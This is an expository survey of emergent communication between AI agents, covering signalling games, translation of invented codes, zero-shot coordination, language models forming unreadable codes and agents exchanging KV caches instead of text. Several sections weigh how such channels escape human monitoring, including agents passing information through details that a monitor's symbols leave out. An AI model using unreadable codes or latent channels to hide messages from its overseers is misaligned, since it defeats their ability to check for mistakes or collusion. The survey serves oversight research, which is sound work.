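The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action, and both get a reward if the action fits the state. For example, the sender sees whether it is raining and raises a red or blue flag, and the receiver brings an umbrella or sunglasses. Using red for rain and blue for sun works every time, but so does the reverse, so only the players' shared habit connects the red flag to rain.

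If there are n states and n signals, there are n! perfect codes, which is 24 for four states and more than 3.6 million for ten. They all earn the same reward, so a pair of agents learns one of them by chance during training. The agents can also get stuck without any code, because the sender has no reason to use signals consistently if the receiver ignores them.

In a referential game, a speaker describes a target to a listener. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) applies such games to methods for putting activations into words and distinguishes two versions. In the generative version, the listener has to rebuild the target from the message, and in the discriminative version, it has to pick the target out from among distractors.

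The choice of distractors affects what the words come to mean. If the target is a red square and the only distractor is a blue square, the speaker needs to convey only the colour. If the distractor is a red circle, only the shape matters. A speaker who can't see the distractors has to include every detail that might be needed. The generative version has no distractors, so a message can score well while leaving out a small but important detail.

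### Success without shared concepts

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni had two neural networks play a referential game with photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats and apples. The sender received two photographs, with the target marked, and sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver got the same photographs in random order and picked the one it took to be the target. The symbols had no meaning at first, and the networks learned only from whether the receiver was right.

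The networks succeeded at least 99% of the time. Of the 100 symbols available, a sender designed to compare the photographs feature by feature used 38 or 58, depending on the form of its input. A more generic sender used only two. Two symbols can be enough because the sender sees both photographs, so a symbol could mean something like "the brighter one".

To find out whether the symbols stood for human concepts, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped objects by the symbol the sender used most for them. They then measured the share of objects that belonged to the most common category, such as mammals or weapons, in their group. The share was 32–46% for the feature-by-feature sender and 19–21% for the generic one, always above chance. The shares rose slightly in a second game, in which the players saw different photographs of the same kinds of object, such as a Chihuahua and a Boston terrier, so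 that details of a particular photograph would be less useful.

These results seemed to show that the agents were developing general concepts. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both games and came to the opposite conclusion. They used representational similarity analysis to compare which photographs each network represented as similar. In the 96 of 100 runs where the agents learned to communicate, the sender's and receiver's similarities correlated at 0.98. But they correlated at only 0.33 with the similarities in the input, which came from a network trained to recognize objects. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender. For a cabin and a telephone, similarity rose from 0.02 in the input to 0.94 in the sender.

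Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. Agents trained on identical photographs still picked the right target 95% of the time, and those trained on different photographs 87% of the time. When the researchers switched the target to the other noise pattern, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. The symbols therefore expressed a comparison between two inputs rather than naming objects. An overseer who recorded which objects went with each symbol could have compiled a plausible dictionary that was mostly wrong.

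One remedy is to teach the agents some human words. Lazaridou and colleagues had the sender spend half of its training naming objects in photographs. The sender then used the correct name for 47% of targets whose names it had learned, compared with 1% by chance. They also asked people to pick the target from the sender's word, using new photographs that mostly showed things it had not learned to name. People chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All ten people who saw the word "dolphin" correctly chose a photograph of the sea.

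### Restrictions that make a code regular

A code is easier for an outsider to learn if its parts keep their meanings in new combinations. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested when this happens. One agent saw an object with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The other had to find out two of these attributes by asking two questions, each a single symbol, and getting a single symbol in reply. The agents learned to answer perfectly for the objects in their training, so the informative test was on new combinations of attributes:

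| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Did the answerer remember the first question? | Both attributes right for new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols. It could describe a red filled triangle as 14 then 31, or as 40 then 1. This code is a long list, so it has no entry for a new object. With 12 answer symbols, the meaning of a symbol still depended on the task and on whether it came first or second.

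When the answerer had no memory, it couldn't tell the first question from the second, so its symbols had to mean the same thing each time. Y then meant "what shape?" and X meant "what colour?". The answer 2 meant "square" after Y and "purple" after X. An outsider could learn this code from a few examples, but the agents adopted it only because Kottur and colleagues had removed the alternatives.

*What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) found a similar effect in language models. Four copies of a small model passed lists of numbers along a chain to work out a sum in steps. In nine of ten comparisons, chains in which each copy saw only its own step were at least 20 percentage points more accurate on new problems than chains in which every copy saw the whole problem. In six of the restricted chains, Marincat replaced a message with one from another problem that had the same intermediate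 result, and the later copies behaved as before 94–100% of the time. The restriction also identified each copy's step, which may explain part of the benefit.

### Translating a signal by the belief it produces

Nobody speaks both an invented code and English, so a translator has no bilingual texts to learn from. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposes translating an agent's signal into the phrase that would lead a listener to the same belief about what the speaker sees. A translator could instead pick the phrase that people use most often in the situations where an agent sends the signal, but a common phrase may convey little information.

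If x is what the speaker sees and z is a message, Bayes' rule gives the listener's belief:

P(x | z) = P(z | x) P(x) / (sum of P(z | x′) P(x′) over all possible x′)

Suppose that the target is equally likely to be a red, an orange or a blue bird. Recordings show that the agent sends a certain signal for 70% of red birds, 20% of orange ones and 10% of blue ones. A listener who receives it should then give the three birds probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. We make the same calculation for human phrases, using records of what people say. Suppose "reddish" leads to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and "blue" to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The Kullback–Leibler divergences from the signal's belief, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), are:

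"reddish": 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.03

"blue": 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.29

The best translation is therefore "reddish". In the full method, the belief also depends on what the listener can see, and the translator averages the divergence over situations where the two messages are likely.

A small divergence also limits the harm to cooperation. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the divergence is D, the expected reward of any action differs between the two beliefs by at most √(D/2). The translated message might make a bad action look better and the best action look worse, each by this amount, so a listener who chooses the action that looks best loses at most twice this, or √(2D). This maximum loss is about 0.23 for "reddish", but the formula gives more than 1 for "blue", so there is no guarantee in that case.

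A translation that matches beliefs can still lead to the wrong action. Suppose that the agents have a word for each of three shapes, a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon, while the human language has only "few sides" and "many sides". The listener must pull the lever that matches the shape's size, "large" or "small". The closest translation of the agents' word for the hexagon is "many sides", but that also describes the octagon, so the listener doesn't know which lever to pull. The false translation "few sides" would make the listener think of the triangle and pull the correct lever. Andreas and colleagues still chose to match beliefs, preferring a true translation to a useful one, because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them.

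One test of the method used a driving game in which two cars that couldn't see each other had to avoid a collision. A model of a human listener used each translated message to guess which of two situations the agent was in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 45% for the most common phrase. With people's own messages it was right 77% of the time, so the translations lost most of the information. The method also did better than both alternatives in simpler games about colours and birds.

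An overseer would also face problems that don't arise in these games. The method can choose only from phrases that people already use, so it translates a signal about something people never mention into the nearest available phrase, even if the fit is poor. As with natural latents, mistakes about rare events, such as a hidden theft, barely affect the score.

### Failing with strangers

Other agents can be outsiders too. In self-play, the usual way to train cooperating agents, a team practises only with itself, so its conventions may fail with anyone else. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies whether agents can cooperate with a stranger at the first meeting. In one of its games, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. A team trained by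 self-play settles on one of the nine, but two agents from separately trained teams match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do better to choose the lever worth 0.9, because it is the only one that both can identify.

Other-play finds this answer by randomly relabelling the parts of the game that are interchangeable. If J is the expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and φ is a relabelling, then other-play maximizes:

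average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

A player who relies on a particular 1-point lever will usually fail to match a partner whose levers have been relabelled, while the 0.9-point lever stays the same under every relabelling.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues then tested other-play on Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They have to play cards of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The colours are interchangeable, so other-play relabels them. The table shows average scores with the training partner and with agents trained separately by the same method:

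| Training | With training partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one failure between self-play agents, a player hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint as "play your second card". Making the agents predict facts about the cards helped at least as much as other-play did, probably because it tied their decisions to something outside their private code. Twenty people each played one game with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15.

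Relabelling doesn't prevent every private convention. One agent trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled. The designers also have to know which parts of the game are interchangeable, although agents in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) discovered suitable relabellings themselves.

Separate teams might also program the same method differently. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, used 11 versions of the code to train other-play agents on Yokai, another cooperative game. Agents that had not trained together scored 4.85 on average when their code differed and 4.89 when it was the same. One team wrote all the versions, so independently written programs might differ more.

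### Starting from literal meanings

Off-belief learning prevents private conventions without needing to know what is interchangeable. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if they were chosen at random, but to expect sensible play from now on. A hint that a card is green still shows that the card is green, because that is true however the partner chose the hint. But the agent can't infer that the card is also playable, since a partner choosing at random wouldn't give the hint for that reason.

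In a small test game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is. A correct guess earns them 10 points, a wrong one loses them 10, and declining to guess earns them 0.5. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game with a score of 1. Self-play agents that trained together agree on what the light means and score 10, but those that trained separately score either 10 or −10, depending on whether their codes match. Under off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the light, so a guess would earn 0 on average and he declines, which earns 0.5. Alice does better by showing him the pet, so the pair scores 10 − 5 = 5 every time, even if they trained separately.

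In games where players take turns, the method has a single solution for a given starting strategy, so separate training runs should agree. We can also repeat it to add conventions in a controlled way. A level 2 agent interprets its partner as a level 1 agent, and so on. Hu, Lerer and colleagues tested four levels in Hanabi, including with an agent that imitated people's recorded games:

| Training | With training partner | With strangers | With the imitation of people |
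|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Because it used no conventions, the level 1 agent scored about three points lower with its training partner, but it cooperated much better than other-play with an agent that imitated people. Higher-level agents regained those points and were still almost as good as level 1 with unfamiliar partners.

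People rely heavily on unstated meanings in this game. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculates how often each play should fail if hints carried only their literal meaning, then subtracts how often plays did fail. Suppose the hints and visible cards leave eight equally likely identities for a card, and five of them would fail. The expected failure rate is then 62.5%, so if such plays fail 40% of the time, the gap is 22.5 percentage points. A gap shows that the partner's choice of hints carried extra information, but doesn't measure how much.

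The gap was 26.2 points for pairs of people, many of whom probably knew a published set of conventions, and −0.6 points for pairs of simple rule-based programs. When people played with AI partners, the gap was 6.2 points with a program that ignored intentions and up to 24.1 with programs that reasoned about them. Across five levels of off-belief learning, the gap rose from 1.6 to 21.7 points. An overseer reading a log of these hints could miss much of what they conveyed despite understanding every word.

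### When language models stop using English

Language models start with a language that people can read, but they may abandon it when they have to keep messages short. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of models to treat a fictional alien. One model could see the symptoms and the other had a list of treatments, which changed each round. They had either 2,000 or 150 characters for their messages. In some runs, they could also discuss their performance between rounds without a limit.

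The models kept to English when the limit was high. When it was low and they could talk between rounds, models from OpenAI and Anthropic invented short codes that people couldn't understand. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model trained on English predicts a text, rose from about 320 to 1,700. The codes had a regular structure, and the models could use combinations they had never seen.

Newcomers learned a code by watching earlier messages and the actions that followed, without seeing the discussions between rounds in which its inventors had defined it. Even some weaker models that had failed to invent codes could do this. An overseer's model could presumably learn a code the same way if it had records of both messages and actions. Records of the discussions would be even more useful.

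Models may not form conventions at all without a strong reason to be brief. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), pairs of people and pairs of AI models repeatedly described pictures to each other. People shortened their exchanges from 3.93 to 2.56 turns as they developed names for the pictures. AI pairs stayed at 2.03 turns because they kept giving full descriptions. They succeeded in 95% of rounds, compared with almost 100% for people.

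By contrast, pairs of AIs in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) settled on consistent descriptions, but pairs of a person and an AI did not, even when a prompt made their messages about as long as those between people. The difficulty may come from how the partners interpret each other rather than from either one's ability. Training may help, since *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that language models got better at forming conventions after training on natural human conversations.

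An overseer who relies on strange wording as a warning sign can miss changes in how agents behave. *SCARCE* (2026) followed teams of language models through long programming projects in which they had to negotiate. The models' behaviour changed over time, but the phrasing of their private reasoning hardly did, and the share of new words fell from about 50% to 12%.

Another approach is to test whether agents mean the same thing by a word before they rely on it. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a protocol that shows agents the same events and certifies a term only if they apply it in nearly the same way. The agents then reason only with certified terms, and they repeat the test later in case a meaning has drifted. The protocol reduced disagreements by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. An overseer could take part as one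 of the agents, but the certificate would cover only the kinds of events tested.

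## Do agents cooperate better by exchanging internal states than by text?

Language models that work together usually write each other messages, which an overseer can also read. They could instead exchange their internal states, which people can't read. This is usually faster than using text, and several studies report that it also leads to more correct answers. But an audit in August 2026 found that, in one well-known design, the receiving model did about as well on standard test questions when it got the internal states for a different question as when it got the right ones. The benefits are clearest when the sender has information that the receiver lacks.

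### Why skip the words?

Text is slow because the sender has to produce it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the receiver then has to process it. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 methods for exchanging internal states, argues that text can also lose information. A token carries at most about 17 bits, while the activation behind it has room for more than 40,000. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, calculated that expressing one activation of Qwen3 8B could take 377 tokens. That figure matches an activation whose 4,096 numbers each independently take one of three values. It measures the activation's capacity, and the information actually stored may be far less.

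Most designs send the KV cache, short for key–value cache. As a language model reads a text, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and stores them. To produce the next token, the layer computes a third list, the query q, and compares it with each stored key. If token i has key kᵢ and value vᵢ, and each list has d numbers, then:

output = sum of wᵢvᵢ over all tokens, where wᵢ is proportional to e^(q · kᵢ / √d)

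The weights wᵢ add up to 1. If there are two tokens and q · k / √d is 2 for the first and 0 for the second, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A mistake in translating a key therefore changes which tokens the receiver draws on, and a mistake in translating a value changes what it gets from them.

### Passing a cache between copies of one model

Sending a cache is easiest when both agents are copies of the same model. In Zou and colleagues' LatentMAS, copies with different instructions act as, for example, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. Instead of writing out its reasoning, each agent uses a fixed matrix to convert its final-layer activation into the form the model expects as input, then feeds it back in as if it were the next token, repeating this up to 80 times. The next agent places the resulting cache in front of its own, and only the last agent writes text.

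Across nine tests, LatentMAS produced 71–84% fewer tokens than agents that exchanged text and ran about four times as fast. Its accuracy was up to 14.6% higher, but the average gain over text for a chain of agents was only 2.8%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Qwen3 8B scored 98.8% with LatentMAS, 99.1% with text and 95.6% as a single agent, so using several agents helped more than changing how they communicated.

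Zou and colleagues also proved that the transfer is lossless, in the sense that the next agent behaves as if it had processed the previous agent's outputs itself. The proof doesn't cover whether those outputs contain anything useful.

### Translating a cache between different models

Different models can have different numbers of layers, keys of different lengths and different ways of dividing text into tokens. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, had both models read the same input and trained a small network to add information from the sender's cache to the receiver's own. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, developed dense alignment, which builds a complete translated cache that the receiver can use even if it hasn't seen the input. The translator works in five steps:

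1. It removes the sender's position markings. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its key. If the sender rotates a pair of numbers by 30° per position, then (1, 0) at position 3 becomes (0, 1), and the translator turns it back by 90°. Values have no such markings.
2. It pairs layers at the same relative depth. If the sender has 36 layers and the receiver has 24, layer 10 of the receiver gets its cache from layer 10 × 36/24 = 15 of the sender, counting from zero. Cache-to-Cache instead pairs the last layers, then the second-to-last and so on, so layer 10 would get layer 22.
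3. It pairs the KV groups, which are the separate sets of keys and values within a layer. If the receiver has eight groups and the sender has four, it uses each sender group twice. If the sender has more groups than the receiver, it ignores the extra ones.
4. It converts the numbers. Each receiver group has one small neural network for keys and one for values, which also change the length of the lists. The translator multiplies the results by a learned weight between 0 and 1, so it can turn down less useful groups.
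5. It rotates the new keys in the receiver's own way.

Cache-to-Cache adds the two caches position by position, so it also has to match the two models' tokens. It splits the text of each receiver token with the sender's tokeniser and, if this gives several tokens, uses the one with the most characters. Dense alignment needs to match tokens only during training. If one model splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able" and the other into "unbeliev" and "able", training compares their caches after "unbeliev" and after "able", where both models have processed the same characters.

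Chen and colleagues first trained the translator to reproduce the receiver's own cache for the same text, the direct matching used in model stitching. They then trained it to help the receiver answer maths and science questions correctly. The first stage matters because a receiver that hasn't been given the input needs much more of the cache. When Qwen3 4B sent its cache to a copy of itself that was also given the question, keeping only 10 of the 288 KV groups reduced accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems from 91.7% to 88.3%. When the copy wasn't given the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups.

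Across six pairs of Qwen3 models and six sets of questions, dense alignment did better than both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of the 36 combinations when the receiver hadn't seen the question. On GSM8K it scored 82–91%, compared with 19–57% for text. A receiver can't guess the answers to maths problems, so the translated caches must have carried the problems. But both alternatives were weak here. Cache-to-Cache was designed for models that read the same input, and a sender using text could have copied out the question.

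When both models could see the question, dense alignment still beat text for every pair on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. The translator had trained on these kinds of questions. Text did better on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, and in five of six comparisons on medical questions.

In another test, two agents each read part of the evidence for a question they hadn't seen, and a third had to answer it. With an 8B model as sender and a 4B model as receiver, the receiver's answer exactly matched the correct one 56% of the time with translated caches, 24% when the senders forwarded their full documents as text, and 36% when the receiver read everything itself. Forwarding the full documents lost no evidence, but the translator had trained on this task, which may account for much of the difference.

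Translated caches also take up far more space than text. Qwen3 8B caches 73,728 numbers for each token, or about 147 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Each direction between two models also needs its own translator, so connecting ten different models in every direction would take 90 translators.

### Other ways to send internal states

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses final-layer activations instead of a cache. In its system, Interlat, the sender writes a plan but passes on the activation behind each token instead of the token. Training rewards the receiver for responding differently to the right activations than to activations from another task. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, a 7B model completed 70.5% of familiar tasks with Interlat, 62.1% without a message and 61.4% with a message about a different task. A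 model trained on written plans completed 67.1%. On competition maths, written plans did slightly better than Interlat, at 38.4% compared with 36.9%. Compressing messages to as few as eight activations made communication up to 24 times faster.

A single translator may not be enough when models come from different families. In *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) trained several translators and a router that picks two of them for each token and weights their outputs in proportion to its scores. They also found that the choice of layers matters. In GPT-2, translating a block of six layers worked best when the block was in the middle. An error in an early layer passes through many later ones, while an error in a late layer leaves few layers to correct it.

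This mixture of translators averaged 57.6% on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions when translating between Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, compared with 39.1% for the best alternative. Its score was 95% of what the receivers got by reading the text themselves. On questions answered with a phrase from the text, the receivers did better with translated caches than with the text. A translation can't add evidence that the text lacks, so training probably also taught the system how to do the task.

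CacheFuse, from Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, needs no training. Both models read the question, and the receiver answers from a weighted average of their caches:

mixed cache = θ × sender's cache + (1 − θ) × receiver's cache

This is possible only if the caches have the same shape, as those of Qwen3 4B and 8B do. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the 4B model scored 78.0% alone, 83.8% with a written hint from the 8B model, and 86.6% with the mixed cache. The 8B model scored 85.0% alone. These scores use the best value of θ for each test. With only the 8B model's cache, the 4B model scored 71.4%, so the two models' coordinates must already correspond fairly well. In the smaller pair, with 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, using only the sender's cache reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing.

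In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each model only part of the evidence. Their translator, XKV, summarizes both models' caches and lets each position in the receiver's cache retrieve the information relevant to it. The message can therefore depend on what the receiver already has, unlike a note written without access to the receiver's state.

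### Faster, more accurate or both?

| Design | Accuracy compared with text | Speed compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 2.8% higher on average | About 4 times as fast |
| Cache-to-Cache | 3.1–5.4% higher | 2.5 times as fast |
| CacheFuse, 8B to 4B | 1.5–2.8 points higher | 12.2 times as fast to the first word, 1.5 times to the end of the answer |
| CacheFuse, 4B to 8B | 0.3–2.1 points lower | 7.9 times as fast to the first word, 1.3 times to the end of the answer |
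| XKV | 52.4 compared with 48.9 | 6.8 times as fast |

Exchanging internal states is faster mainly because the sender doesn't have to write a message. In one test of Cache-to-Cache with two small models, a question took 1,596 milliseconds with text, of which the sender spent 1,312 writing its message. Cache-to-Cache took 445 milliseconds, and the receiver working alone took 308. CacheFuse's speed advantage shrinks from 12.2 times to 1.5 times because the receiver still has to write out the answer.

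The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. The text used for comparison was often weak, such as the one-sentence hint in the CacheFuse study. A trained translator can also make the receiver better at answering a type of question, and averaging two caches might help as averaging two people's guesses does. Better scores therefore don't prove that the sender passed the receiver any information about the question.

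### Does it matter which cache the receiver gets?

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this in LatentMAS by changing only the contents of the cache. The receiver, its instructions and the size and layout of the cache stayed the same. In the most important test, they gave the receiver the cache for another question from the same batch. Shuffling the caches in this way leaves the overall set unchanged, so any loss of accuracy must come from the mismatch:

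pairing effect = accuracy with the matching cache − accuracy with another question's cache

They also tried a cache of zeros and one of random numbers with the same average and spread as the real cache.

Cheng and colleagues first checked that their test could detect communication, since a pairing effect of zero would otherwise mean little. They used questions that the receiver couldn't answer alone. The sender saw four invented facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver had to choose which of the four names went with a given word. With the matching cache, Qwen3 8B answered every question correctly. With another question's cache, it was right only 11% of the time, and about 64% of its answers were the ones that would have been right for the other question, which shows that the receiver was using what the cache contained.

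They then turned to ordinary tests, where the receiver could see the whole question. The table shows Qwen3 8B's accuracy:

| Cache | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MedQA (medical questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 93.7% | 96.6% | 75.2% |
| From another question | 93.7% | 97.0% | 74.8% |
| Zeros | 93.0% | 96.2% | 60.5% |
| None | 93.0% | 96.6% | 64.2% |

The matching cache had no clear advantage on any of the three tests. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 models and tests, Cheng and colleagues ruled out an advantage larger than 2.8 points, the average gain reported for LatentMAS. The only advantage they detected was 1.5 points, for Qwen3 4B on GSM8K. They detected none for a Mistral model, but its results varied too much to rule out an advantage larger than 2.8 points. Random caches reduced accuracy to almost zero in every Qwen3 test, so the receivers weren't ignoring the cache.

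The MedQA results show that a cache can help without communicating anything about the question. Any real cache raised accuracy by more than 10 points over no cache, but the matching cache added only 0.4 points over a mismatched one. Part of the benefit came from getting the receiver to use the right format, since the scoring program couldn't read 22% of the answers without a cache, compared with about 1% with the matching cache. For Qwen3 4B on ARC-Challenge, removing the cache raised accuracy from 88.3% to 95.6%.

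The GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions may have been too easy for a message to help, but a quarter of the MedQA answers were still wrong. The audit left out the longer programming tasks on which LatentMAS had reported some of its largest gains, because those tests have too few questions for the audit's method.

Even the success with invented facts may not be due to the "latent thoughts" that give LatentMAS its name. The full cache also includes entries for the sender's prompt, which contains the facts. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the entries from the sender's silent reasoning, accuracy fell to about 3.5%. But the receiver also stopped giving readable answers in most cases, so this result doesn't establish where the facts were stored.

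An earlier LatentMAS experiment seemed to show that caches were better than text. The agents still reasoned silently, but passed on a written version of their thoughts instead of the cache, and accuracy fell. However, they passed on only the last 128 tokens of that text. On GSM8K this version scored 85.5%, while ordinary agents that wrote out their reasoning and exchanged it in full scored 92.3%. The experiment therefore combined the effect of using text with the effect of discarding most of it.

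Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with invented facts on two other systems. KVComm sends the cache from only some layers, 11 of 36 in this case. All three had Qwen3 8B as the receiver:

| Cache | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 100% | 32% | 23% |
| From another question | 11% | 23% | 23% |
| Irrelevant facts in the same format | 24% | 24% | 21% |
| Zeros | 2% | 24% | 6% |

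KVComm passed on a little of the information, and Cache-to-Cache passed on none that the test could detect. This is a harsh test of Cache-to-Cache, which trains on inputs that both models can read, and it used a pair of models that wasn't in that paper's main results. Still, it shows that a channel can't always carry the information a receiver needs.

### Separating shared thoughts from private ones

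A group of agents might work better if each received only the information it needed. In October 2025, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, set out conditions under which we could work out which latent variables two agents share and which belong to only one. They call these variables thoughts. If Z is the list of thoughts and H is the agents' combined internal states, they assume that:

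H = f(Z)

The function f is unknown, and each part of H may depend on only some of the thoughts. In their example, two agents decide how to get to the airport. The first cares about luggage and speed and chooses a car, while the second cares about speed and punctuality and chooses a train. Speed is a shared thought, and luggage and punctuality are private ones.

Many sets of variables could generate the same states, so the method looks for the set with the fewest dependencies. Suppose we try to mix the thoughts together:

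| Variables | First agent depends on | Second agent depends on | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| luggage, speed, punctuality | luggage, speed | speed, punctuality | 4 |
| luggage, (speed + luggage), punctuality | first two | all three | 5 |
| (luggage + speed), speed, punctuality | first two | last two | 4 |

The second row mixes a private thought into the shared one. To recover speed for the second agent, we then have to subtract luggage. This adds a dependency, so the search rejects the mixture. Zheng and colleagues prove that shared thoughts can be separated from private ones in general, and that we can recover which agent has which thought, though not what the thoughts are called.

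The third result is that an agent's private thoughts can be separated from everything the other agent has. This seems to need a further assumption, because the last row mixes speed into luggage without adding a dependency. Requiring the thoughts to vary independently would rule out that mixing.

The proofs also assume that f is smooth and invertible, so the recorded states must preserve every thought, and that the states vary enough to reveal all the dependencies. These are demanding conditions for language models. ThoughtComm, the method Zheng and colleagues built on the theory, uses only each agent's activation at its last token, which might leave out some of what the agent has represented. It extracts variables with an autoencoder that penalizes dependencies, then gives each agent the relevant ones as a prefix to its next input. An overseer could use the dependencies to see which agents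 share a variable, but would still have to find out what the variable means.

### What an overseer loses

Agents that exchange text leave a record that people can search for mistakes or signs of collusion. Liu considers this the decisive advantage of text, and describes a compromise in which agents use text wherever people need to check their work and exchange internal states elsewhere. But an overseer may not know in advance which messages will need checking. If the agents also exchange caches, the text can be an incomplete account of what they told each other.

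The experiments on caches suggest two ways to investigate a message that people can't read. Since receivers could solve maths problems they had seen only through a translated cache, an overseer could give the cache to a copy of the receiver and ask it to describe the contents in text. As with other methods for putting internal states into words, the description might be fluent but wrong. The overseer could also swap in a cache from another task and see whether the receiver's behaviour changes. This doesn't require a translation, but it shows only whether the message affects the receiver, not what it means.

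Another option is to make every message pass through a small set of symbols. A method called vector quantization stores a list of standard vectors, e₁, e₂ and so on, and replaces each internal state z with the number of the closest one:

symbol = the k for which the distance between z and eₖ is smallest

For example, if e₁ is (0, 0) and e₂ is (10, 10), a state of (1, 2) becomes symbol 1. If the receiver gets only the symbols, a log of them records everything the sender passed on. But if the agents exchange the original states and the overseer only computes symbols from them, the agents can communicate through details that the symbols leave out.

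*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) tested this kind of coding on a video model rather than on messages between agents. It sorted the model's internal states into eight symbols and compared videos of different actions. The symbols' frequencies differed significantly between actions, but the symbols carried only 0.04–0.12 bits of information about which action a video showed, out of a possible 3. They also had no established meanings, so an overseer would still have to interpret them, as with the codes that agents invent. A larger set could carry more, but even a million symbols would allow only 20 bits per symbol, about as much as a token of text.

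## Can a model's internal states be put into words an overseer can trust?

An overseer still has to interpret a log of numbered symbols. A reader, meaning any method that turns an activation into text, is meant to avoid this step by producing ordinary words. Readers have helped Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to find the causes of strange behaviour and to notice when a model suspects a test without mentioning it. But their text often contains confabulations, fluent claims that are untrue of the model or its input. In experiments from October 2026, monitors that saw only a reader's text could usually identify the conversation it came from, but could barely distinguish a true account of that conversation from a nearly identical false one.

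### Reading an activation as a list of words

The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is the simplest reader and needs no training. It takes an activation h from an earlier layer and scores each possible next word as the model normally does at its last layer:

score of word y = norm(h) · v(y)

Here v(y) is the model's list of numbers for word y, and norm is the rescaling the model normally applies to its last activation. Suppose norm(h) is (2, 1), and the lists are (1, 1) for "bridge", (1, 0) for "river" and (0, 1) for "road". The scores are 3, 2 and 1, so "bridge" ranks first.

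This works only as far as the earlier layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. The Jacobian lens takes the layers in between into account. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a network's later state changes when we slightly change each number in an activation. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one linear map per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, calculating a separate table for each group and learning how much weight to give each group. The weights mostly discarded groups that gave poor results. In their preliminary tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

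Both lenses produce lists of single words. A list might include "Russian" without showing whether the word describes the user, the topic or the language of the model's reply.

### Asking questions about activations

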